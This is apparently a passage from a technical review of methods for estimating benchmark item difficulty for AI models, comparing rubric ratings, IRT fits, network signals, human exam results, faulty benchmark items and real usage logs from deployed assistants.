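A question with values of 0.7, 0.95, 1, 1 and 0.6 has a difficulty of 0.85, above the 0.7 that Wang and colleagues require for their "hard" subset. If its picture contained a helpful sign, the fourth value would be 0 and the difficulty would fall to 0.65, below the cut-off. A single yes-or-no criterion can therefore determine whether a question enters the subset. The size of the relevant region matters less in practice because the region is small in most of the pictures, which puts its value close to 1.

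GPT-4o answered 37% of the 129 hard questions correctly and 68% of the full set, which implies about 78% on the other 371. Some of this difference comes from the facts the questions ask about rather than the pictures. When the question named the pictured object, so that the model did not need the image, GPT-4o scored 57% on the hard questions and 78% on the full set.

The index thus separates an easier group from a harder one. Wang and colleagues also found that questions models got wrong tended to have higher scores than those they got right. This is weaker evidence than a correlation across individual questions, because it doesn't show how accurately the index ranks them. The index also leaves out clutter, a factor that the visual-search study *How hard can it be?* considered. A small object on an empty beach and the same object in a crowded shop could get the same score.

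The ImageNet-X labels, which people assigned to describe the pictures, did no better. Mayo and colleagues found no correlation between these labels and minimum viewing time. The table shows how common some of the labels were among the easiest and hardest ImageNet pictures in their study.

| ImageNet-X label | Recognised in 17 ms | Recognised only in 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 20.7% | 27.3% |
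| Colour | 22.8% | 16.9% |
| Pattern | 27.6% | 19.4% |
| Pose | 21.4% | 22.7% |
| Partial view | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Another object in the way | 0% | 0% |

The percentages for each group of pictures add up to 100% across all 16 labels, so the analysis apparently counted one label per picture. A dark photograph of a partly hidden object, taken from an odd angle, would then count under only one of those labels. The labels also describe whole photographs, while the viewers saw crops. A richer description might do better, but Mayo and colleagues could not say what it should contain. To them, easy pictures look like typical examples of the object, while hard ones are unusual in many ways, including poor lighting, hidden parts and blur.

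### Rating what an item demands

An evaluator can also ask a person or a language model to judge what a question requires, instead of counting its features. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rating scales for this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two rate how unusual the task is and how much time a competent person would need to read and complete it. The method, called ADeLe, appeared in *Nature* in 2026, according to *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations involved.

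Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". A written rubric describes every level and gives three example questions for it. Each question gets a rating on every scale instead of a single difficulty score. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for reasoning with numbers.

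Separate scales help explain why an item is hard. If a benchmark builder puts ten simple additions into one item and requires all ten answers to be right, the failure rate rises, but the arithmetic is as simple as before. On these scales, only the time rating goes up. Multiple-choice questions also get a nineteenth number, the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% with four options.

GPT-4o used rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had five people rate a sample, discuss their disagreements and settle on a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with that consensus averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect, and was at least 0.75 on every scale. GPT-4o therefore applied the rubrics much as people did, but this agreement doesn't establish whether the ratings predict failure.

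To test that, the team trained a simple statistical model for each of 15 language models. It used each question's 18 ratings and guessing number to predict whether the language model would answer correctly. For comparison, the team trained one predictor on the words of the question and another by fine-tuning a Llama language model on the full text. The team measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

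| Questions to predict | 18 ratings and guessing number | Words of the question | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings-based predictor did as well as the fine-tuned Llama. The Llama took 300 hours of computing per language model, while the ratings-based predictor took 4 seconds to train once GPT-4o had rated the questions. On new tasks, the ratings-based predictor did better. In the most demanding test, which held back entire benchmarks, its AUROC fell to 0.75, with larger drops for models that reason at length before answering, and the other two predictors did much worse. This test is the most informative for an evaluator interested in real inputs, because users' questions don't come from any of the 20 benchmarks.

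The predicted probabilities were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual success rates on new benchmarks by about 4 percentage points on average. This accuracy matters more than ranking when the aim is to estimate what share of a set a model will fail.

Unlike fitted difficulties, which depend on the group of models that took the test, a question's rating stays the same when stronger models appear. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which uses the same scales, calls the approach "criterion-referenced" because the levels come from written descriptions of what a task demands instead of a group's performance. An evaluator could therefore rate a benchmark and a sample of users' questions with the same rubrics and compare the two without an answer key.

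However, the comparison would be between profiles, and the rubrics don't determine whether a question with a 4 for logic and a 1 for knowledge is harder than one with a 2 for logic and a 3 for knowledge. To get a single difficulty, an evaluator has to choose a scale or use a particular model's predicted chance of failure, which makes difficulty depend on test-takers again.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues used the profiles to look for gaps in the benchmarks. Few questions demanded much spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds. On many scales, the ratings clustered at zero and around 3 or 4, so most benchmarks either did not test the ability or tested it at a medium level. Several benchmarks about time and dates had low ratings throughout. Few questions rated near the top of the scale, and even at level 5 the best of the 15 models succeeded fairly often. Testing today's much stronger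 systems would require questions rated well above 5.

### Asking a language model how hard a question is

Asking a language model to rate an item's difficulty directly, without a rubric, is quicker, but the results are less encouraging. In the tests for *Easy2Hard-Bench*, GPT-4 Turbo was only somewhat better than chance at identifying which of two science or common-sense questions was harder for other language models.

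Asking a model a narrower question may work better. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o only to rate, from 0 to 1, how popular the required fact was likely to be in language models' training text. GPT-4o tended to fail on facts it had rated as less popular, and other models showed a similar pattern. A popularity rating can't capture the reasoning steps a question requires, but obscurity may account for most of the difficulty of questions that only require recalling a fact.

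The 18 scales may have performed better for reasons other than their rubrics. The *Easy2Hard-Bench* test used comparisons within a single dataset, where questions resemble each other. The tests of the 18 scales mixed questions from many benchmarks, and broad differences between kinds of question are easier to detect. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are also old, and newer models may be better judges.

### Training a model to predict difficulty

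If enough fitted difficulties are available, a model can learn to predict them from the text of the questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, want to avoid running many models on every question added to a benchmark, which is normally necessary before IRT can estimate the question's difficulty.

Truong and colleagues start from the one-parameter formula, which ordinarily treats each question's difficulty as a separate unknown, and use a function to compute the difficulty instead. A language model turns the question and information about its dataset into a list of numbers, which the function converts into a difficulty. Training adjusts the function so that its difficulties make the recorded answers as probable as possible. The trained function can then give a difficulty to a question that no model has attempted. They call this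 *amortized calibration* because the work of training is spread over all later questions.

Truong and colleagues used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets and the answers of 172 language models. When they fitted each question's difficulty separately, the one-parameter formula predicted held-back answers with an AUROC of 0.83. They report that difficulties predicted from content perform similarly and require far fewer resources.

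This seems hard to reconcile with MMLU, where the text encoder explained only 12.7% of the variance. The range of the data may explain the difference. With 22 datasets, a predictor can gain a lot by learning which datasets generally have harder questions, just as the subject label was informative within MMLU. That knowledge is useful for adding questions to a known dataset, but it would help much less with users' questions, which don't belong to any of the 22. Testing this explanation would require measuring the predictor's accuracy within single datasets and on datasets it has never seen.

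Predicted difficulties also vary less than the real ones, because a predictor with little information gives values close to the average. MMLU's fitted difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24, but a regression that explains 12.7% of their variance gives predictions with a standard deviation of only about 0.8. If both followed a bell curve around zero, 9% of the questions would have a fitted difficulty above 3, but only about one in 10,000 would have a predicted difficulty that high. An evaluator who used the predictions to measure the benchmark's difficulty mix would conclude that it had almost no very hard questions.

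The average predicted difficulty of a large set can still be about right, because errors on individual questions partly cancel. An evaluator can widen the predicted distribution to allow for the predictor's typical error, but that error is known only for questions with fitted difficulties and could be larger for users' questions.

### Signals from inside one network

A neural network's behaviour can also indicate how difficult an item is. Mayo and colleagues computed three such signals from one image classifier, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and compared them with how long people needed to see each picture.

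One signal is how early in training the network gets an image right. This is a proxy for the *c-score*, the chance that a network classifies an image correctly when that image was not in its training data. Computing the c-score exactly would require training separate networks for each image. Mayo and colleagues instead trained one network for 90 passes over the data and tested it on the experiment's images after each pass. Each image's score is the share of tests in which the network classified it correctly, so hard images get low scores. An image classified correctly in 72 of the 90 tests would get 0.8.

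Another score is *prediction depth*, the layer at which the network's answer settles. To measure it, Mayo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess the object in an image from the layer output at each of 16 points in the network. If the guesses are "lemon, banana, banana, padlock" and then "banana" at every later point, the answer settles at the fifth point. The answer settles later for hard images. The measure does not depend on whether the final answer is right.

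The last is the size of the smallest change to the image that makes the network change its answer. The method, known as the *fast gradient sign method*, works out for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would increase the network's error, then shifts all pixels in those directions by the same small amount, ε:

changed image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

Mayo and colleagues increased ε, the size of the change made to an image, until the network's answer changed. If a tiny ε is enough, the network was close to a different answer. Among images the network had classified correctly, the ones people found hard needed a smaller ε.

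All three signals were related to minimum viewing time in the expected direction. Mayo and colleagues used them together to sort images by whether people need up to 50 milliseconds, 100 to 250 milliseconds, or 10 seconds to recognise them. This placed 47.7% of the images in the correct group.

They describe this as above chance, which is 33% if the three groups are equally large. But the percentages in the ImageNet-X analysis imply that about half of the images in the full data belong to the fastest group, so always choosing that group would be right about half the time. The 47.7% is therefore informative only if the test weighted the three groups equally. Even then, the three signals would put more than half of the images in the wrong group.

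The introduction to the same paper instead states that the three signals account for about half of the *variance* in difficulty. Variance explained is different from the share of images sorted correctly, and a predictor can do well on one and badly on the other. The 47.7% figure is safer to use because it comes from the detailed results.

Learning speed and prediction depth followed human difficulty only for images that the network classified correctly. For misclassified images, the learning-speed score was low whether people found the image easy or hard. Mayo and colleagues also tried to measure how large a change would *correct* each wrong answer, but found no clear relationship with viewing time. The final network misclassified 1,475 of the 4,771 images, so for almost a third of them these signals are of little use for estimating how hard the image is for people.

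## Where the measures of difficulty agree and disagree

School grades, exam results, completion times and model failures can all serve as measures of difficulty, but an evaluator often has only one of them. One measure can safely replace another only if both rank the same items in much the same order. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared these measures and often found weak agreement.

### Human labels and model failures

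In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fitted the one-parameter formula to Open LLM Leaderboard answers from more than 4,000 language models on each of six main datasets. They then compared the fitted difficulties with the lengths of questions and answers, and with labels such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most rank correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table shows the three highest and some of the lowest.

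| Label or feature | Dataset | Rank correlation with fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | MATH | 0.56 |
| Reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Length of the question | BIG-Bench Hard | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of the answer | GPQA-Extended | −0.17 |
| Length of the answer | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The same feature can correlate with higher difficulty on one benchmark and lower difficulty on another. The MATH data included only problems from the hardest of that dataset's five levels, which may have weakened some of the correlations found there.

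School grade was also a poor predictor of difficulty for the models. A third-grade science question about a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving was among the hardest tenth for them, while an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do was among the easiest tenth. Expert ratings of the science questions were little better, much like the GPQA writers' labels that NIST examined.

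Unstable difficulty estimates cannot explain this. When Kordi and colleagues refitted the difficulties with a random quarter of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.998). The comparison shows that school grades predict model failures badly. Kordi and colleagues conclude more broadly that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a school grade records when pupils learn a topic, and nobody counted how many pupils got these questions wrong.

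People's direct comparisons of questions can agree with model failures much better than grade labels do. In *RankLLM* (2026), a paper on the EIP ranking method, 20 people judged which of two questions from the same subject was harder. Difficulties computed from a pool of models of many sizes matched the majority's choice 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues had found similar agreement for GSM8K but much less for science questions. Someone comparing two questions can notice things that a grade label leaves out, though their judgment is still only an opinion.

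### Students' exam results

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of questions for language models with their difficulty in tests on real students. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, an American college admission test. More than 300 medical students had answered each medical question. The team fitted the one-parameter formula to the answers of 21 language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, to estimate how difficult each question was for the models.

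| Exam | Questions | Rank correlation, students and models | Hard for students, but over 90% of models succeed | Easy for students, but most models fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 667 | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge reading | 793 | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The second-to-last column is a share of the third of questions that students found hardest, and the last column is a share of the third they found easiest. Models often easily answered questions that students found hard, but they rarely failed questions that students found easy.

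The low correlations partly reflect how few mistakes the models made. On three-quarters of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models were right, so there is little basis for ranking those questions by how hard the models found them. The correlation of 0.13 mainly shows that the exam was too easy to reveal what these models struggle with, not that models and medical students struggle with different questions. Today's stronger models would make even fewer mistakes on it.

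### Do larger models come closer to people?

Li and colleagues also showed each model the questions with their correct answers and asked it to rate how hard the questions would be. On average, a model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.28 with how hard the questions were for students.

Larger models gave somewhat better ratings than smaller ones of the same generation. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.35 between the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and from 0.31 to 0.40 between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. But more capable models did not reliably give better ratings. GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, yet its ratings had a correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

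The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students' results, and the more capable models agreed with each other most. Li and colleagues call this a "machine consensus". Agreement among several strong models is therefore weak evidence that they have judged human difficulty correctly. Combining the ratings of the best 14 models raised the correlation for SAT mathematics from 0.56 to 0.66, but on the medical questions adding more models made the ratings worse almost immediately.

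Asking a model to act as a weaker student was no substitute for real students either. The model's accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point.

Across the four exams, the correlation between the models' actual failures and student difficulty averages 0.28, the same as for a typical model's difficulty ratings, and only the better raters' ratings correlate more strongly. These figures don't clearly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the models' failures match student difficulty even less well than their ratings do.

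The consensus concerns ratings, and there is less evidence on whether models fail the same items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven models on 58 word puzzles. The models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.46 with each other, and each model's correlation with human difficulty was between 0.28 and 0.42. These results are consistent with shared weaknesses, but the first figure is for whole puzzles and the second is for single words.

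### Quick tasks that defeat computer agents

Models rarely failed exam questions that people found easy, but they often failed computer tasks that people found easy. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 office and creative jobs, such as filing an expense claim from receipts in several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours.

In this benchmark, a task counts as easy for people if it takes them under 30 minutes and hard if it takes over two hours. It counts as hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of the available credit on average, and easy if they earned more than 70%. Of the tasks that are hard for people, 76.3% were also hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of medium-length tasks and 44.4% of those that are easy for people. Only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people were also easy for agents.

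Some tasks that are quick for people are hard for agents because agents see the screen only through occasional screenshots. In one task, an advertisement drifts across a booking site. A person can close it easily, but by the time an agent clicks, the close button has moved. Checking an edited video by eye is hard for agents for a similar reason.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still did worse on the *OSWORLD 2.0* tasks that take people longer. They fully completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none of those over 163 minutes. But human time predicts success less well on these tasks than on METR's software tasks, and *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that findings about time horizons carry over only partly to general computer use.

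The 44.4% figure may come from only nine tasks, since the percentages for the easy group fit a split of four, four and one. The builders were also looking for long tasks that challenge agents, so they may have included short tasks only if they were hard for some other reason. The result shows that quick tasks can be hard for agents, but not how often this is true of the quick jobs people do every day.

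### Images made to be easy or hard

Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, tested whether image classifiers fail in the order people would expect. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of easy, medium and hard pictures, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew them. An easy picture might show a whole golden retriever, and a hard one just its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves. This produced 36,000 images in 12,000 sets, each with one easy, one medium and one hard picture.

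A model follows the expected order if it never gets a harder picture right after getting an easier one wrong. Most models did so in 80–90% of the sets. But accurate models score well on this measure by chance. A model that was right 90% of the time at every difficulty level would follow the order in 82% of sets.

The individual patterns are better evidence. The most common was success on the easy and medium pictures and failure on the hard one, and the least common was success on the hard picture alone, so the hard pictures are harder for the classifiers. But the difficulty levels came from GPT-4's descriptions rather than tests on people, so the study shows only that obvious obstacles such as hidden parts make pictures harder for models. It doesn't rule out pictures that are hard only for models. ObjectNet suggests there are many, because its photographs are harder than ImageNet's for models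 but about equally hard for people.

### Balanced for people, lopsided for models

These disagreements affect anyone who builds a set with a chosen difficulty mix. Suppose an evaluator takes half of a medical test from the third of questions that students find hardest and half from the third they find easiest. The test is balanced for students, but at the rates in the exam study, over 90% of the models would solve 70% of the hard half, and most models would pass every question in the easy half. Only about 15% of the test would be hard for students and still challenge a fair number of models.

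Balancing a set by model difficulty can likewise leave it unbalanced by human difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that the questions at each level of human difficulty were spread roughly evenly over ten levels of model difficulty. If 80% of such a collection is eighth-grade questions, a set with equal numbers from each level of model difficulty will still be about 80% eighth-grade.

The same problem arises in matching a benchmark to real inputs. If grade level hardly predicts which questions models fail, giving the benchmark the same mix of grade levels as users' questions would barely correct the score. Any such adjustment works only as well as the chosen measure of difficulty predicts success for the systems being tested.

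An evaluation set made up only of items that are hard for models can also miss unreliable performance on easy ones. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the hardest items in a dataset, performance on easy items often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

### Hard items and broken items

A model can also fail an item because the item is faulty. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have several defensible answers, or the grading program may reject a correct answer. Any of these faults can make an item look very hard.

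Such faults are common. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty. Of the virology questions checked, 57% were faulty and about a third had a wrong answer key. Some econometrics questions refer to an equation that they don't include.

Removing the faulty questions can change how models rank. The largest Llama 3.1 model came 16th on the full set of virology questions but tied for first on the sound ones. In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues take as possible evidence that the models had memorised the published answers. If they had, a wrong answer key would not make a question look harder than the rest.

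Lesser flaws can also shift difficulty. *BenchMarker* (2026) compares the fitted difficulties of multiple-choice questions with and without defects. In all four benchmarks where the comparison was possible, questions with two or more writing flaws were harder for models. In MMLU, questions that models may have seen in training were easier, with an average difficulty of −0.42 against −0.06 for the others.

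### How response patterns reveal faulty items

If the answer key to a four-option question is wrong, strong models choose the correct option and the grader marks them wrong. Weak models guess, and match the faulty key about a quarter of the time. The success rate therefore falls as ability rises, which gives the item a *negative discrimination*.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use this idea to decide which items experts should read first. They prove that under the one-parameter formula, success on any item is positively correlated with success on every other item, so they look for items whose results tend to correlate negatively with the rest of the benchmark. In the best case, as described earlier, experts confirmed that most of the flagged items were faulty.

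Some of these faults would be hard to spot without the response data. One safety question, written in slang, uses "bird" to mean a woman, and models that wrote a story about actual birds scored better. In a Thai exam, the scanning software misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct option.

The method also flags some sound items. Its proof assumes that a single ability determines success, but a question that depends on an unusual skill can correlate negatively with the rest of the benchmark if the models with that skill are otherwise weak. A small or uniform group of models can produce the same pattern by chance. Truong and colleagues found that the method was more accurate with more models and more varied ones, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

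When every model fails an item, the results do not vary, so they cannot show whether the item is broken or just hard. A formula that caps the chance of success, such as PSN-IRT's, does not resolve this either. When Kordi and colleagues tried such a formula, it placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

Repeated failure by one strong model is another sign that an item may be faulty, especially if the model keeps giving the same answer. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, had Llama 3.1 70B answer each GSM8K question 50 times. They picked out 18 questions that it answered correctly at most 10% of the time and to which it mostly gave the same answer. When they read these questions, they found that eight (44%) were mislabelled or ambiguous. The other ten were apparently sound questions that the model consistently misunderstood. Deleting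 all 18 without reading them would have removed more good hard questions than bad ones.

### How a few errors fill the hardest tenth

A benchmark of 1,000 questions with a 5% error rate has 50 faulty questions. The table shows how many of the hardest 100 are faulty, depending on how concentrated the errors are among the harder questions.

| Share of faulty questions in the hardest tenth | Faulty questions there | Share of the hardest tenth that is faulty |
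|---|---|---|
| 10% (no harder than other questions) | 5 | 5% |
| 30% | 15 | 15% |
| 80% | 40 | 40% |
| 100% | 50 | 50% |

In Paquin and Jain's fitted MMLU difficulties, about 6% of the rechecked questions were flagged as erroneous, and these were on average about two units harder than the rest. If difficulty is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a little under a third of the flagged questions would be among the hardest tenth of the rechecked questions, and they would make up about a fifth of that tenth.

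SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, shows a much stronger concentration of faults among the problems that look hard. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), which is 16% of the full set.

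Many of the faulty problems had tests that rejected correct repairs. In one, the tests required a function name that was not in the problem description. A model that solved every problem except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the benchmark's apparent room for improvement therefore consisted of faulty problems.

OpenAI had already tried to remove such faults when it created this version of the benchmark. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 34.1% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, and a review led by AI agents put the figure at 27.4%. Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests let incomplete repairs pass. Cleaning up a benchmark can therefore make its sound items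 look harder as well as easier.

Mislabelled questions sometimes make up a small share of the hardest items. Kordi and colleagues read samples from the hardest tenth of GSM8K and found only five mislabelled questions, less than 4% of that tenth. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of mostly modest open models, which also failed many sound questions. Stronger models solve more of the sound questions but still fail many of the faulty ones, so the faulty share of the hardest tenth should rise as models improve. The hardest items could therefore need rechecking each time difficulty is re-estimated with stronger models.

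## Records of what people ask of deployed systems

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of real requests. These logs show what people ask about much more clearly than how hard the requests are, because they rarely include correct answers or a record of how long a person would have needed. This limits their use in judging whether a benchmark is easier or harder than ordinary use.

### How hard are the requests sent to Claude?

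Some of the most direct evidence comes from the Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) randomly sampled a million conversations from its chat service, Claude.ai, and a million exchanges from its API, through which businesses connect Claude to their own software. All date from one week in November 2025. Claude then read each transcript and estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI and whether the task had succeeded.

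| Requests | Average human time | Success rate, in Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, all | 3.1 hours | 67% |
| Claude.ai, software development | 3.3 hours | 61% |
| Claude.ai, everyday personal tasks | 1.8 hours | 78% |
| API, all | 1.7 hours | 49% |

API records are single exchanges, some of them from the middle of a longer session, so the two services are not directly comparable.

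An average time does not show the mix of difficulty. If 90 requests in 100 took half an hour and the other ten took 26.5 hours, the average would be 3.1 hours. The average also varies between studies. Anthropic's earlier *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* estimated it at about 90 minutes. People may have started to bring longer tasks, or differences in the sample and estimating method may have changed the result.

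Tasks that would take people longer seem to be harder for Claude in real use. On the API, success fell from about 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of more than five hours. Anthropic fitted a straight line to these results, and it crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for Claude.ai would cross 50% at about 19 hours if the trend stayed linear. METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model behind most of the sample, is about two hours. Claude.ai users can break a task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, which may explain part of the difference.

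Each point on Anthropic's graph is an average for groups of work tasks, and one task category, such as correcting errors in software, can include both quick and slow requests. Claude also supplied the times and the success judgements, so if it misread a transcript, both could be affected. Anthropic checked its new measures against a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and says they are right in direction but not exact.

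The time estimates are rough too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's estimates with 34 estimates by people, using coding transcripts from METR's own staff. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the human ones, with a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms. On a set of software tickets, Anthropic had found a correlation of only 0.46 to 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.67 for human estimates. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*, Anthropic's method pulls the estimates for short and long tasks towards the middle. A difficulty mix computed from them would therefore have too few very easy and very hard requests.

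### How WildBench turned a log into a harder test

Benchmark builders can also take their items directly from a log. To build *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. They removed requests of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and conversations that were toxic, not in English or longer than five turns. They also removed near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device.

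Three language models, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, then rated each remaining task on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". The team discarded every task that all three rated easy or very easy. From the rest it drew 1,500 tasks, keeping the shares of writing, coding and other categories close to those in the log. Human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

WildBench resembles WildChat in its topics but is harder by design. Lin and colleagues call its mix of tasks natural, which is fair for the categories but not for difficulty. Their description of the filtering doesn't include the number of tasks discarded as easy, which would have given a rough estimate of how much of the WildChat log the filtering models would rate as easy.

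The filter suited WildBench's purpose of telling models apart. WildBench's comparison scores correlated at 0.98 with top models' ratings on hard tasks in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. This is good evidence that WildBench ranks strong models as voters do on hard requests, but it doesn't show how well any of them handles a typical request.

ArenaHard, another benchmark from 2024, takes 500 tasks from Chatbot Arena. Lin and colleagues point out that more than 57% of them are about writing or debugging code. To represent ordinary use, ArenaHard would need a different mix of topics, whereas WildBench mainly lacks easy tasks. Lin and colleagues also criticise a third benchmark, AlpacaEval, for simple questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" But if people often ask chatbots such questions, a benchmark of ordinary use should include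 them.

### Repeated requests

Removing near-duplicates also changes the mix of requests, because people often send the same request several times with small changes. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, found 275,635 requests for stories in a newer version of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations, and grouped those with similar wording. Of these requests, 68,271 had no close match. The other 75% fell into 22,999 groups, averaging nine requests each.

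Someone who looked at one conversation at a time would miss most of these repeats. When Deshmukh and colleagues traced a request to an earlier version, that version was in a different conversation 94% of the time.

Whether to keep the repeats depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To estimate what share of requests a system will handle well, an evaluator should count all nine versions, because the system has to answer all of them. For the share of distinct tasks, each group should count once. The two methods will give different mixes of easy and hard requests if people retry hard ones more often. Story writers may be an exception, since many seem to be exploring variations rather than trying to fix a failed response.

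Length filters can also remove many requests. Deshmukh and colleagues excluded requests with fewer than 20 words before looking for stories, which removed about a third of the English-language requests in this version of WildChat. WildBench's limit of 10 tokens is less strict. Removing so many short requests could easily change the difficulty mix, even though short requests are not always easy.

### A benchmark that claims to match real requests

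TravelBench, a test of AI travel assistants, is unusual because its makers say that its mix of difficulty levels matches real use. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Itinerary Planning*) collected requests from four months of logs at Amap, Alibaba's map service. Initial filtering left about 5,000, from which they chose 500 that an assistant can usually complete without asking the user anything, 500 that require follow-up questions, and 100 that it cannot complete with its tools.

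Cheng and colleagues measured the difficulty of the 1,000 solvable requests by averaging the number of times four models called a tool, such as a place search or a route planner. Most requests fell in the middle of the range, with few at either end. The researchers say this pattern matches the difficulty of real requests, but they offer no data or citation for this.

Cheng and colleagues' selection method also makes a match less likely. They ranked requests for variety by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen. If 95 of 100 requests asked for the nearest car park in slightly different words, and the other five asked for five unrelated things, the first six picks would probably be one car-park request and all five unusual ones. The researchers say that their sampling largely preserved the log's mix of user intents, but requests with the same general intent can differ greatly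 in difficulty.

The equal split between requests with and without follow-up questions was also a design choice. Requests with follow-up questions generally involve more tool calls, so a different split would have changed the mix of difficulty. Counting tool calls in a random sample of the original log would have tested the claim directly.

The evidence for tool calls as a measure of difficulty is somewhat better. On requests without follow-up questions, GPT-5.1 scored 74 out of 100 overall, 68 on the 100 requests with the most tool calls and 65 on the 50 with the most. For requests with follow-up questions, the scores were 70, 63 and 60. But the AI judge also took off points for unnecessary tool calls, so extra calls could lower a score even when the request was not especially hard. The test also doesn't show whether requests with very few calls are easier than those with a moderate number.

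TravelBench also differs from real use because GPT-4.1 plays the user and reveals the user's preferences only when the assistant asks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real people from WildChat, using a measure of difference that is 0 when two groups behave identically. Two groups of real people differed by 0.03 on coding tasks and 0.02 on writing tasks, while the closest simulators differed from real people by 0.25 on coding and 0.41 on writing. The study measured behaviour rather than difficulty, and did not cover travel. But a task becomes harder for an assistant if the user volunteers less information, so realistic opening requests alone don't guarantee a realistic mix of difficulty.

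### Similar topics do not mean similar difficulty

Comparing a benchmark with real requests is much easier for wording than for difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the wording of 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public chatbot log, with that of AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of prompts that test whether a model will help with harmful requests.

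The harm-test prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to real queries, according to two measures of similarity. The first counted shared words, giving more weight to rare ones, and the second used a neural network to compare meaning. Average similarity among the prompts was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while their similarity to the real queries was 0.057 and 0.055.

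A harm test should differ from everyday conversation. Kaur notes that the log mostly contains ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how closely the tests resemble real attempts at misuse.

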